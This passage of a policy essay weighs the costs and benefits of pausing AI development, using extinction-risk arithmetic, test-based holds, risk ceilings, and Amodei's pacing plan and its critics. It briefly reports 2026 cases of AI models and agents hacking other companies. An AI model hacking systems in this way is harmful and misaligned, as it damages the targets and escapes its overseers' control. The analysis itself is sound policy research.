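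A legal ban could last longer than a shortage of money. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* says there is a considerable chance that society will impose an indefinite ban in practice, and compares it with the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that parents pass to their children. Governments may never lift those bans unless they become impossible to enforce. The comparison is imperfect because few people want a clone, while AI offers companies and armies a large advantage, so there would be much more pressure to lift an AI ban. But governments might also build stronger institutions to enforce it.

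The researcher Katja Grace thinks a very long stop is unlikely. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) compares worrying about one to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget it. Grace also objects to the idea that people must decide now because their successors will be less able to act. She admits she may be missing something, since so many people around her disagree.

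Grace has the stronger argument on permanence. A permanent stop would require every later generation to make the same choice. If there were only a 5 per cent chance of a restart in each decade, the chance that AI development was still stopped after a thousand years would be about 0.6 per cent. This reasoning would fail if a world government used the pause to gain lasting control over all computing, or if civilisation collapsed before anyone restarted. Grace gives no figure for the risk of a permanent stop, and the difference between 1 and 5 per cent matters for a safeguard that cuts x by only one point.

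People who want a worldwide ban usually do not want it to be permanent. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that he and his co-author, Nate Soares, would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds, and they reject the idea that the choice is now or never. But Bostrom points out that the treaty they propose has no time limit. A government that signed such a treaty would rely on its successors to share Yudkowsky and Soares's intentions. A treaty that expired unless governments renewed it would have a lower q, but governments would be more likely to let it lapse too early.

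The safeguards under discussion differ enormously in q. A misuse filter on one model or Anthropic's six-week delay has almost no chance of ending AI development, but a global treaty might end it. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, probably with international coordination, so permanent loss is a more serious objection to his plan than to Amodei's. A developer who raises this objection should have to show how the particular safeguard would become permanent.

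### The yearly cost of other extinction risks

Even if a pause is certain to end, people might go extinct during it from an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that advanced AI would have helped them avoid.

Let h be the background risk, the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI, and let f be the share of it that advanced AI would remove. A year's delay then adds about f × h to the risk of extinction. If h is 0.1 per cent and f is one half, the delay adds 0.05 percentage points, so it leaves the total risk unchanged if it cuts x by the same amount. Among eight billion people, 0.05 percentage points is four million expected deaths.

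| Background risk (h) | Share that AI removes (f) | Cost of a year's delay | Expected deaths among people alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | All | 0.001 points | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | A tenth | 0.01 points | 800,000 |
| 0.1% | Half | 0.05 points | 4 million |
| 1% | Half | 0.5 points | 40 million |

On the impersonal view, a background risk of 0.05 points is more than half a million times the direct loss from delaying a billion-year future by one year. On this view, background risk is therefore the main reason to hurry. For people alive today, the same risk is equivalent to four million deaths a year, or about 11,000 a day. This is similar to the medical loss, which is 8,500 deaths a day if advanced AI would prevent 5 per cent of all deaths.

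If a regulator counts the extra background risk as a sacrifice and applies a D of 10, the delay only has to cut x by 0.005 points. The regulator would then accept ten units of one extinction risk to remove one unit of another. If the regulator nets the two risks instead, the break-even point remains 0.05 points. Netting seems much more sensible here, because extinction by a virus would be as bad for humanity as extinction by AI.

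#### How high the background risk is

If h is 0.1 per cent, natural disasters account for very little of it. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years. If natural disasters had a 0.1 per cent chance of wiping them out each year, their chance of surviving that long would have been about 1 in 10¹³⁰. Even with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the first row of the table, it would have been only 5 per cent.

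The rest of the risk must come from human activity, and there is no long record from which to estimate it. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI. This leaves roughly 7 per cent for everything else, or 0.07 per cent a year. His figures are personal judgements, and they cover collapses from which humanity never recovers as well as extinction. So 0.1 per cent a year is a reasonable round number, but probably a little high for extinction alone.

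The risk h may rise. Ord, in *Existential risk and the future of humanity*, expects it to increase with each century of technological progress unless people make serious efforts to protect themselves, and Bostrom expects it to increase as other powerful technologies emerge. If h doubled, the loss from each year's delay would also double.

### How long to wait when both risks matter

Binder's 2021 model finds the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival. It leaves out the years that individuals gain or lose and assumes that a successful launch removes all background risk.

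Each year of waiting exposes humanity to h, but also lets researchers reduce x. If they remove a share r of the remaining risk every year, the gain is r × x and the loss is h × (1 − x). It is best to wait until the two are equal, which happens when

x = h ÷ (h + r)

If h is 0.1 per cent and r is about 10 per cent, the best launch risk is roughly 1 per cent. In the table, x starts at 20 per cent and researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, as in the earlier example for people alive today. The last two rows add f and D to Binder's formula.

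| What the decision counts | Wait before launch | x at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life of people alive today | 8 months | 18.6% |
| Humanity's survival, h = 1% | 8 years | 8.7% |
| Humanity's survival, h = 0.1% | 29 years | 0.9% |
| As above, but AI removes half of h | 36 years | 0.5% |
| As above, with D = 10 | 57 years | 0.05% |

If humanity waits 29 years before launching, its chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is about 96 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if it launches at once. But in the last row, a D of 10 adds about 21 years to the wait, and the extra years lower humanity's chance of survival by more than half a percentage point, or about 50 million expected deaths at today's population.

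Governments may use a different h from the one that suits humanity. A state that fears destruction in a nuclear war could put the yearly risk to itself at 1 per cent and accept an x of almost 9 per cent. Binder warns that safety research could then backfire. At an x of 12 per cent, the state would wait. If a foreign laboratory then published a method that cut x to 8 per cent, the state would launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until x was near 1 per cent.

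If background risk never falls below some fixed level, humanity will eventually go extinct, and Binder finds that it should at some point launch the system, however dangerous it is. With h fixed at 0.1 per cent, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 years, so w would be one-millionth of a billion-year future. These results depend mainly on the assumption that h never falls. If vaccines, arms treaties or settlements on other planets could reduce it without advanced AI, w would be much higher and a permanent ban would lose much less.

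### Growing out of a dangerous period

Some economists argue that faster growth can make extinction less likely even if it raises the yearly risk for a while. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in 2020 and again, with Philip Trammell, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). A commenter offers it as an answer to Ord in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*.

According to Bostrom's summary of the 2020 version, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on protection from them. As people grow richer, money matters less to them and they spend more of it on safety, so faster growth leads to heavy spending on protection sooner.

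Suppose the dangerous period would last 100 years with a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, for a total of about 10 per cent. If growth is twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years. Even if the yearly risk rises to 0.15 per cent, the total falls to about 7.5 per cent. But if the yearly risk triples, the total rises to about 15 per cent, and slower growth would have been safer.

This argument for hurrying applies well to background risk, which accumulates with time, but poorly to the transition risk, which people face once, at the launch, whenever it happens. It can even support a pause, because if the ordinary economy keeps growing in the meantime, people will be richer when they launch the system and probably willing to spend more on making it safe. The argument also assumes that they can turn money into safety, which is less certain for AI than for vaccines or flood barriers.

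### When AI adds to the background risk

So far, f has been positive, but advanced AI could also make other extinction risks worse. It could help amateurs make viruses, and it could speed up the invention of weapons along with the rest of science. A state that expected a rival to launch superintelligence first might also start a war to prevent the launch.

Events in 2026 made some of this less hypothetical. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) recounts that by March Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state, and that by July AI agents from OpenAI were hacking other companies. Neither came close to causing extinction, but the same skills could help an attacker break into a laboratory or a military network, and no AI system yet existed that could protect the whole world from such attacks.

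If advanced AI removed 60 per cent of the background risk but permanently added new risk equal to 80 per cent of it, f would be −0.2. With h at 0.1 per cent, each year of delay would then lower the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points, even if researchers made no progress on x. Bostrom instead expects an aligned superintelligence to reduce the background risk overall, since it could help to prevent wars and counter new bioweapons. He may be right, though it would have to protect people from every other powerful AI system as well as from one another. To avoid double counting, a regulator should not lower f for attacks that AI would make possible if the estimate of lives protected (B) already includes them.

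If AI raises background risk only temporarily, the effect of a delay depends on how people use the extra time. Suppose AI adds 0.02 percentage points of risk a year for five years, while attackers are ahead of defenders, and then halves h from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent a year. A one-year delay postpones both stages. If nobody uses the extra year, the dangerous stage still adds 0.1 points in total, and the delay adds the usual 0.05 points by postponing the fall in h. If governments use the year to stockpile vaccines and repair software, and this halves the risk added in the dangerous stage, the 0.05 points saved offset the 0.05 points added by the delay.

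## Deciding when the test gives no single answer

Philosophers disagree about future generations, but a regulator still has to permit the drug-design company's release, forbid it or attach conditions.

Regulators and developers could break the question into smaller ones, base the length of a hold on test results, compare expected losses without a disproportion factor (D), or set a maximum risk that applies regardless of the benefits. These procedures need different information, and an interested party could abuse any of them.

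### One safeguard at a time

In an earlier example, a one-year hold protected 100 lives, led to 400 deaths and cost £50 million. With D at 10, the hold was required under the sacrifice method but rejected under netting. Now suppose those totals come from a misuse filter and a hold combined. The table uses invented figures, and each row shows only what an option adds to the next cheaper one.

| Option | Extra lives protected (B) | Extra lives forgone (L) | Extra cost (C) | Result |
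|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, compared with no safeguard | 75 | 5 | £6 million | Adopt |
| Filter and a month's hold, compared with the filter alone | 20 | 30 | £4 million | Disputed |
| Filter and a year's hold, compared with a month's | 5 | 365 | £40 million | Refuse |

The sacrifice method, netting and the two duties give the same answer for the first and last rows and differ only on the month's hold, which protects 20 people and leads to 30 deaths. A regulator who gives the protected lives twice the weight of others would require the hold, and one who counts all lives equally would not. This disagreement is moral, but it concerns 50 people instead of 500. Rejecting the whole package because 400 is more than 100 would also mean losing the filter, which saves 70 lives overall.

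A regulator using this method has to estimate what each step adds, which is harder than estimating the total because safeguards overlap. The company can also cheat by leaving out options that would lose fewer benefits, so that a year's hold looks like the only way to be safe. A regulator who wants a long hold could divide it into single days, none of which seems long enough to matter. Both tricks are harder if an independent body writes the list of options before anyone estimates the deaths.

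### A hold that depends on test results

A fixed one-year hold runs for the full year even if testers find after a month that the model is harmless. Bostrom models a more flexible approach, in which developers decide after each safety test whether to launch or keep working.

In his model, developers have just built AGI and think its chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. Researchers then make the system safer, quickly at first and more slowly later, and test it each time they have cut the risk by another fifth. The chance that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

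A single result can change the estimate a lot. If the risk is r, the system passes with probability 1 − r. Leaving aside any improvement between tests, the average risk after one pass is

sum of r × (1 − r) ÷ sum of (1 − r) = 0.685 ÷ 3.5 = 20%

A second pass lowers it to 12 per cent. If the system fails the first test instead, the average rises to 80 per cent.

Bostrom finds that the best policy usually includes a short delay. Developers typically launch within a year or two if the system was fairly safe to begin with, and wait longer if it keeps failing tests. Compared with developers who start out equally ignorant and never test, they sometimes launch earlier and sometimes launch at lower risk, and people are better off on average in both cases. The improvement is small in percentage terms, which he attributes partly to his tests being infrequent and insensitive. Real tests might do more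 good, because they can also help researchers decide what to fix.

The tests become rarer as safety research slows down. At the rates in his example of a pause after AGI, researchers would run about two tests in the first 16 months, two more in the next five years, and then one every 11 years. Many people would soon be dying while researchers waited for one more result. The tests also cannot separate moderate risks from one another. A system with a 10 per cent risk has a 59 per cent chance of passing five tests in a row, and a system with a 20 per cent risk has a 33 per cent chance. Five passes are therefore weak evidence that the risk is 10 per cent rather than 20, although the difference amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

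#### Acting on a failed test

Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers are "willing and able" to act on them. Ignoring a warning has the same effect as failing to detect the danger. In the earlier example of launching now or waiting a year for research, the wait was worthwhile only if researchers detected at least 63 per cent of dangerous systems. If they detect 80 per cent and the company acts on three-quarters of their warnings, only 60 per cent of dangerous systems are stopped in time. The company would then do better to launch immediately, because the disasters prevented would not make up for the patients who die during the wait.

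A company can also repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. If the risk is 80 per cent and the company runs ten independent tests, it has an 89 per cent chance of at least one pass to show a regulator. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), reviews evidence that many supposedly external audits allow this kind of selection. The developer may choose and pay the auditor, decide what the audit covers and be able to block publication of bad results. A policy based on tests therefore needs to require the company to publish every result and to give somebody outside the company the power to stop the launch.

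#### Fourteen ways a pause can misfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. Several would reduce the number of lives protected. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military projects exempted on national security grounds. Signatories to a treaty might cheat. Companies might fill in forms instead of reducing real dangers. If a pause comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause again when it matters.

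Progress in chips and algorithms could also continue during the pause. Developers could then build much more powerful systems as soon as the pause ended, and society would have had no practice with the weaker ones in between. Bostrom calls this build-up an "overhang".

Other items on the list are themselves harms, such as a recession, political violence, or a system of enforcement that pushes governments towards totalitarianism. A pause could also become permanent by accident, because the people in charge may think "not today" each time the launch date arrives. Bostrom compares this with a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water.

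A regulator can include these failures in B by averaging over pauses that work and pauses that don't. If a pause that works protects 100 people, but one that drives development to a careless rival causes 60 extra deaths, a 1-in-4 chance of the second outcome reduces B from 100 to 60. The average will still be too high if the regulator assumes every other pause works as planned.

The danger also depends on who pauses. A leading company can pause until a rival catches up, and this requires no new bureaucracy. A government moratorium can last longer, but it carries more risk of militarisation and of remaining in force after it stops being useful. A tightly enforced worldwide ban could prevent development from moving elsewhere, but it is the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom sees some room for limited agreements, such as the United States and China suspending their largest training runs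 for a fixed period while inspectors check that the data centres are idle.

His list covers only ways a pause could go wrong, apart from a brief mention of possible good side effects such as more money for safety research. Someone could write an equally long list of ways a hurried launch might go wrong, so the length of his list is weak evidence of which choice is better.

### Comparing the losses openly

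A regulator could drop D, publish a range for the deaths on each side and explain the decision. Anyone who wanted to give more weight to the people at risk from AI would have to say so, instead of relying on a factor that inspectors developed for costs measured in money.

Suppose a hold might prevent 10, 100 or 1,000 deaths and lead to 50, 150 or 450, with each figure equally likely and the two numbers independent of each other. Comparing the middle figures, 100 and 150, counts against the hold, but comparing the averages, 370 and about 217, favours it. The hold leads to more deaths than it prevents in five of the nine possible combinations, but on average it saves a net total of about 153 lives.

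Publishing only the middle figures or only the averages would hide this. The whole case for the hold depends on the possibility that it protects 1,000 people. The regulator should next find out how plausible that is, perhaps by asking whether an amateur with the model's help could make a virus that spreads.

But the same feature makes the method easy to manipulate. If the company persuades the regulator that L could be as high as 1,000 instead of 450, the average rises to 400 and the hold no longer looks worthwhile. A safety campaigner can do the same to B. One body should therefore produce both ranges by the same method and record who proposed each extreme.

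Numbers can also make a guess look like a measurement. Ziosi and colleagues note that a single score can conceal uncertainty, and that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as an estimate. There is no relevant historical record for loss of control over AI. An open comparison suits a misuse filter much better than the chance of extinction, because with a filter testers can at least measure how much a model helps an amateur.

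### A ceiling that no benefit can raise

Under a ceiling on risk, a developer is not allowed to release a model whose risk is above the ceiling. The regulator then doesn't need to estimate how many patients the model might save, which is the hardest estimate in the comparison.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines how such a limit could work. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. A company whose model crosses it must add protection.

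Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits when choosing the risk limit, but not when estimating the risk. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should matter and how to treat uncertainty. This resembles justification in radiation protection, where a minister considers the benefit once. It also makes it harder for a company to look at its sales forecast first and then decide that a risk is acceptable.

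They do not recommend an absolute ceiling, because they consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable and think a strict limit would give companies a reason to produce low ones. They suggest using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They think both kinds of risk estimate should "inform" decisions without determining them. HSE's unacceptable region is closer to a ceiling that benefits cannot raise, though HSE allows for exceptional reasons.

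An absolute ceiling on risk can lead to many preventable deaths when a system is just above the limit. Suppose the limit on the chance of extinction is 1 in 10,000 and a system's estimated risk is 1 in 9,000. Bringing the system below the limit saves about 89,000 lives on average. If that takes a year, and advanced AI would prevent 5 per cent of all deaths, 3.1 million people die during the delay whom the AI would have saved. Nobody can estimate the risk accurately enough to distinguish 1 in 9,000 from 1 in 10,000.

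A ceiling on the risk of launching also leaves out the risk of waiting. In the earlier model of humanity's survival, with a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it was best to launch once the transition risk had fallen to about 1 per cent. At the same rate of safety progress, reaching 1 in 10,000 would take another 44 years. During that time humanity would face more than 4 percentage points of background risk to remove about 1 point of risk from AI. A ceiling that low makes sense only if other measures can reduce the background risk in the meantime.

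These problems are smaller for a single model or a risk of misuse, but the risks allowed for each model can add up. If a government allows each model a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and companies release 100 models, the total chance is about 1 per cent. A sensible limit would cover the combined risk from all of a company's models, or the whole industry's, over a fixed period.

#### What developers do about benefits

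At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate protection. Koessler and colleagues found that year that many developers seemed to consider benefits to society, but that none appeared to have clear limits on how much harm they would accept.

The plainest wording cited on benefits is in Google's 2018 principles. Where there was a material risk of harm, the company promised to proceed "only where we believe that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks". "Substantially" works much like D in the gross disproportion test, because a benefit slightly larger than the harm is not enough. With a factor of 2, a model expected to lead to 100 deaths would have to save more than 200 people. However, the promise gives no number, and "we believe" leaves the judgement to Google.

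Ziosi and colleagues report that by April 2026 leading developers relied on capability thresholds, but in different ways. At Meta, reaching a threshold could lead the company to stop developing a model or not release it. At Anthropic and OpenAI, reaching higher thresholds triggered stricter safety and security standards. Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also begun to use safety cases for particular risks.

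Under a rule of this kind, the company judges whether protection is adequate without considering how many patients are waiting. Benefits therefore affect the outcome only through where the company sets the threshold and what it considers adequate. This keeps hypothetical cures out of individual release decisions, but as a result nobody outside the company can tell how much weight those cures received.

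The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin as well as a threshold. The margin allows for abilities that testers failed to draw out, improvements after the assessment and users who get round the safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often leave out the margin. They also find that developers judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to combine these judgements, so it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out an otherwise safe model.

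Older industries sometimes combine risks by a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which accepts a new risk if equal or greater reductions elsewhere offset it. A developer could use it to argue that a model may create some danger because it helps to prevent pandemics. A ceiling on risk would then become a limit on net risk, so a government that wants a firm limit has to say whether it allows such offsets.

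Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, describes a November memo in which OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing the next threshold. They warn that even a perfectly aligned system "may also be beyond our control". A limit on intelligence would be easier to monitor than a limit on the chance of extinction, if people can agree on how to measure intelligence, but it could also hold back a harmless system that is very good at medicine.

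### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei's proposals of November 2026 combine several of these procedures. In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thought failing to build AI "deprives humanity of benefits" but building it too fast was "reckless". His second essay proposes five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

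According to the details Lifland quotes, companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even internal training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A much more capable model would face the 60-to-90-day waiting period before it could help build better ones, and an agency could lengthen that period.

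These measures differ greatly when judged one at a time. Assessments, audits and evaluators take money and staff time but need not delay any medicine, so L is close to zero unless the paperwork holds up a release. The waiting period leaves more lives unsaved. The power to block models could leave almost none or a great many unsaved, depending on how often the government used it. An objection to blocking is therefore not a reason to reject the audits.

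#### A pause as soon as possible

The AI Futures Project supports the assessments, audits and evaluators, but does not think they are enough. Lifland and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race.

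They accept that risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over which models to block. They would still let the government block models, because they think this is better than trusting companies to "accurately weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities". But they prefer to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such a cap has the advantage that an inspector can check it without knowing whether a particular model is safe, which nobody can currently determine reliably.

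The more benefit a pause delays, the more it has to reduce the risk of extinction. If advanced AI would prevent 5 per cent of deaths, a year's pause has to cut that risk by about 0.04 percentage points to protect as many lives as are lost to the delay. If AI would also halve a background extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the cut has to be about 0.09 points. If AI would prevent every death, the cut has to be roughly 0.8 points. Someone who puts the transition risk at 10 per cent or more could reasonably expect a year of serious work to achieve a cut that large, but someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent could not.

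Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He believes companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That is a promise to act on evidence, but it has no stated test or threshold, and the company would judge its own results. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's standard of safety is "woefully inadequate", although he agrees with much of the proposed law.

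#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, makes the opposite objection. He called the November plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by hindering new competitors. Two months earlier, Sacks had told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

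Anthropic certainly has an interest. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that the company was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. A leading company can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over far more sales than a small rival can. The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, so the leader would stop first and rivals would get two or three months to catch up. A government could deal with much of the remaining problem by exempting small companies whose models are not at the frontier.

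In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than make companies seek approval. Product liability lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. It has a big advantage over every procedure that relies on forecasts, because a court can examine what actually happened. It also leaves a company free to act quickly if it trusts its safeguards.

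Liability is much less effective for very large disasters. At the official British value of preventing a fatality, an outbreak that killed 100,000 people would be a loss of £226 billion. A company worth £50 billion could pay less than a quarter of that, so it would have a reason to take too much risk. After human extinction, nobody could enforce liability at all. Amodei wants to keep existing liability and add regulation, which seems a better fit for a technology whose accidents could be minor or enormous.

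### Building the brakes before using them

Society can prepare for a slowdown in AI development without deciding to have one. Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, centres his argument on this point in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He distinguishes three abilities that humanity needs: making more capable AI safe, judging how dangerous it is, and holding back development when safety requires it. He calls the last "capability restraint".

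Carlsmith starts from the possibility that researchers will need more time than a race allows. In his view, someone who admits this but opposes restraint has in effect accepted that, if survival requires a major slowdown, "our plan is to die". He acknowledges that delay would deprive present-day people of the benefits of safe superintelligence and could leave civilisation exposed to other dangers. He still thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would restrain AI quite a lot, and that there is a strong case for at least having the option to do so.

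The option to stop AI development is worth having even if people will probably never use it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that humanity will have to stop in order to survive, and in that case a 1 per cent chance that preparations made now would decide whether it can. Those preparations would protect, on average, 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people. Setting up inspections and tracking the chips that AI companies buy would take money and political effort, but would hardly delay any new medicines.

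Carlsmith is less confident about how restraint would work in practice. Governments can track computing power because companies need a lot of it and get it through a narrow supply chain, but better algorithms are much harder to detect. As algorithms improve, a hidden data centre that was harmless at the start of a pause could become dangerous before it ends.

He also distinguishes stopping development ("red-lighting") from approving the next step once it is safe ("green-lighting"). Governments may find approval harder to arrange, since inspectors from several countries might need to see algorithms that companies and states want to keep secret. If governments agree only on how to stop, they could later have no accepted way to start again, and patients would keep waiting for a system that had become safe enough to use.

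He worries most that international restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian governments an advantage. These dangers do not fit easily into B or L, because people can survive a dictatorship and still lose a great deal. An emergency brake could reduce them if it had a fixed expiry date and required more than one institution to pull it and a public vote to renew it. But each of these conditions would also make the brake slower to pull or easier to release, when a few weeks might matter.
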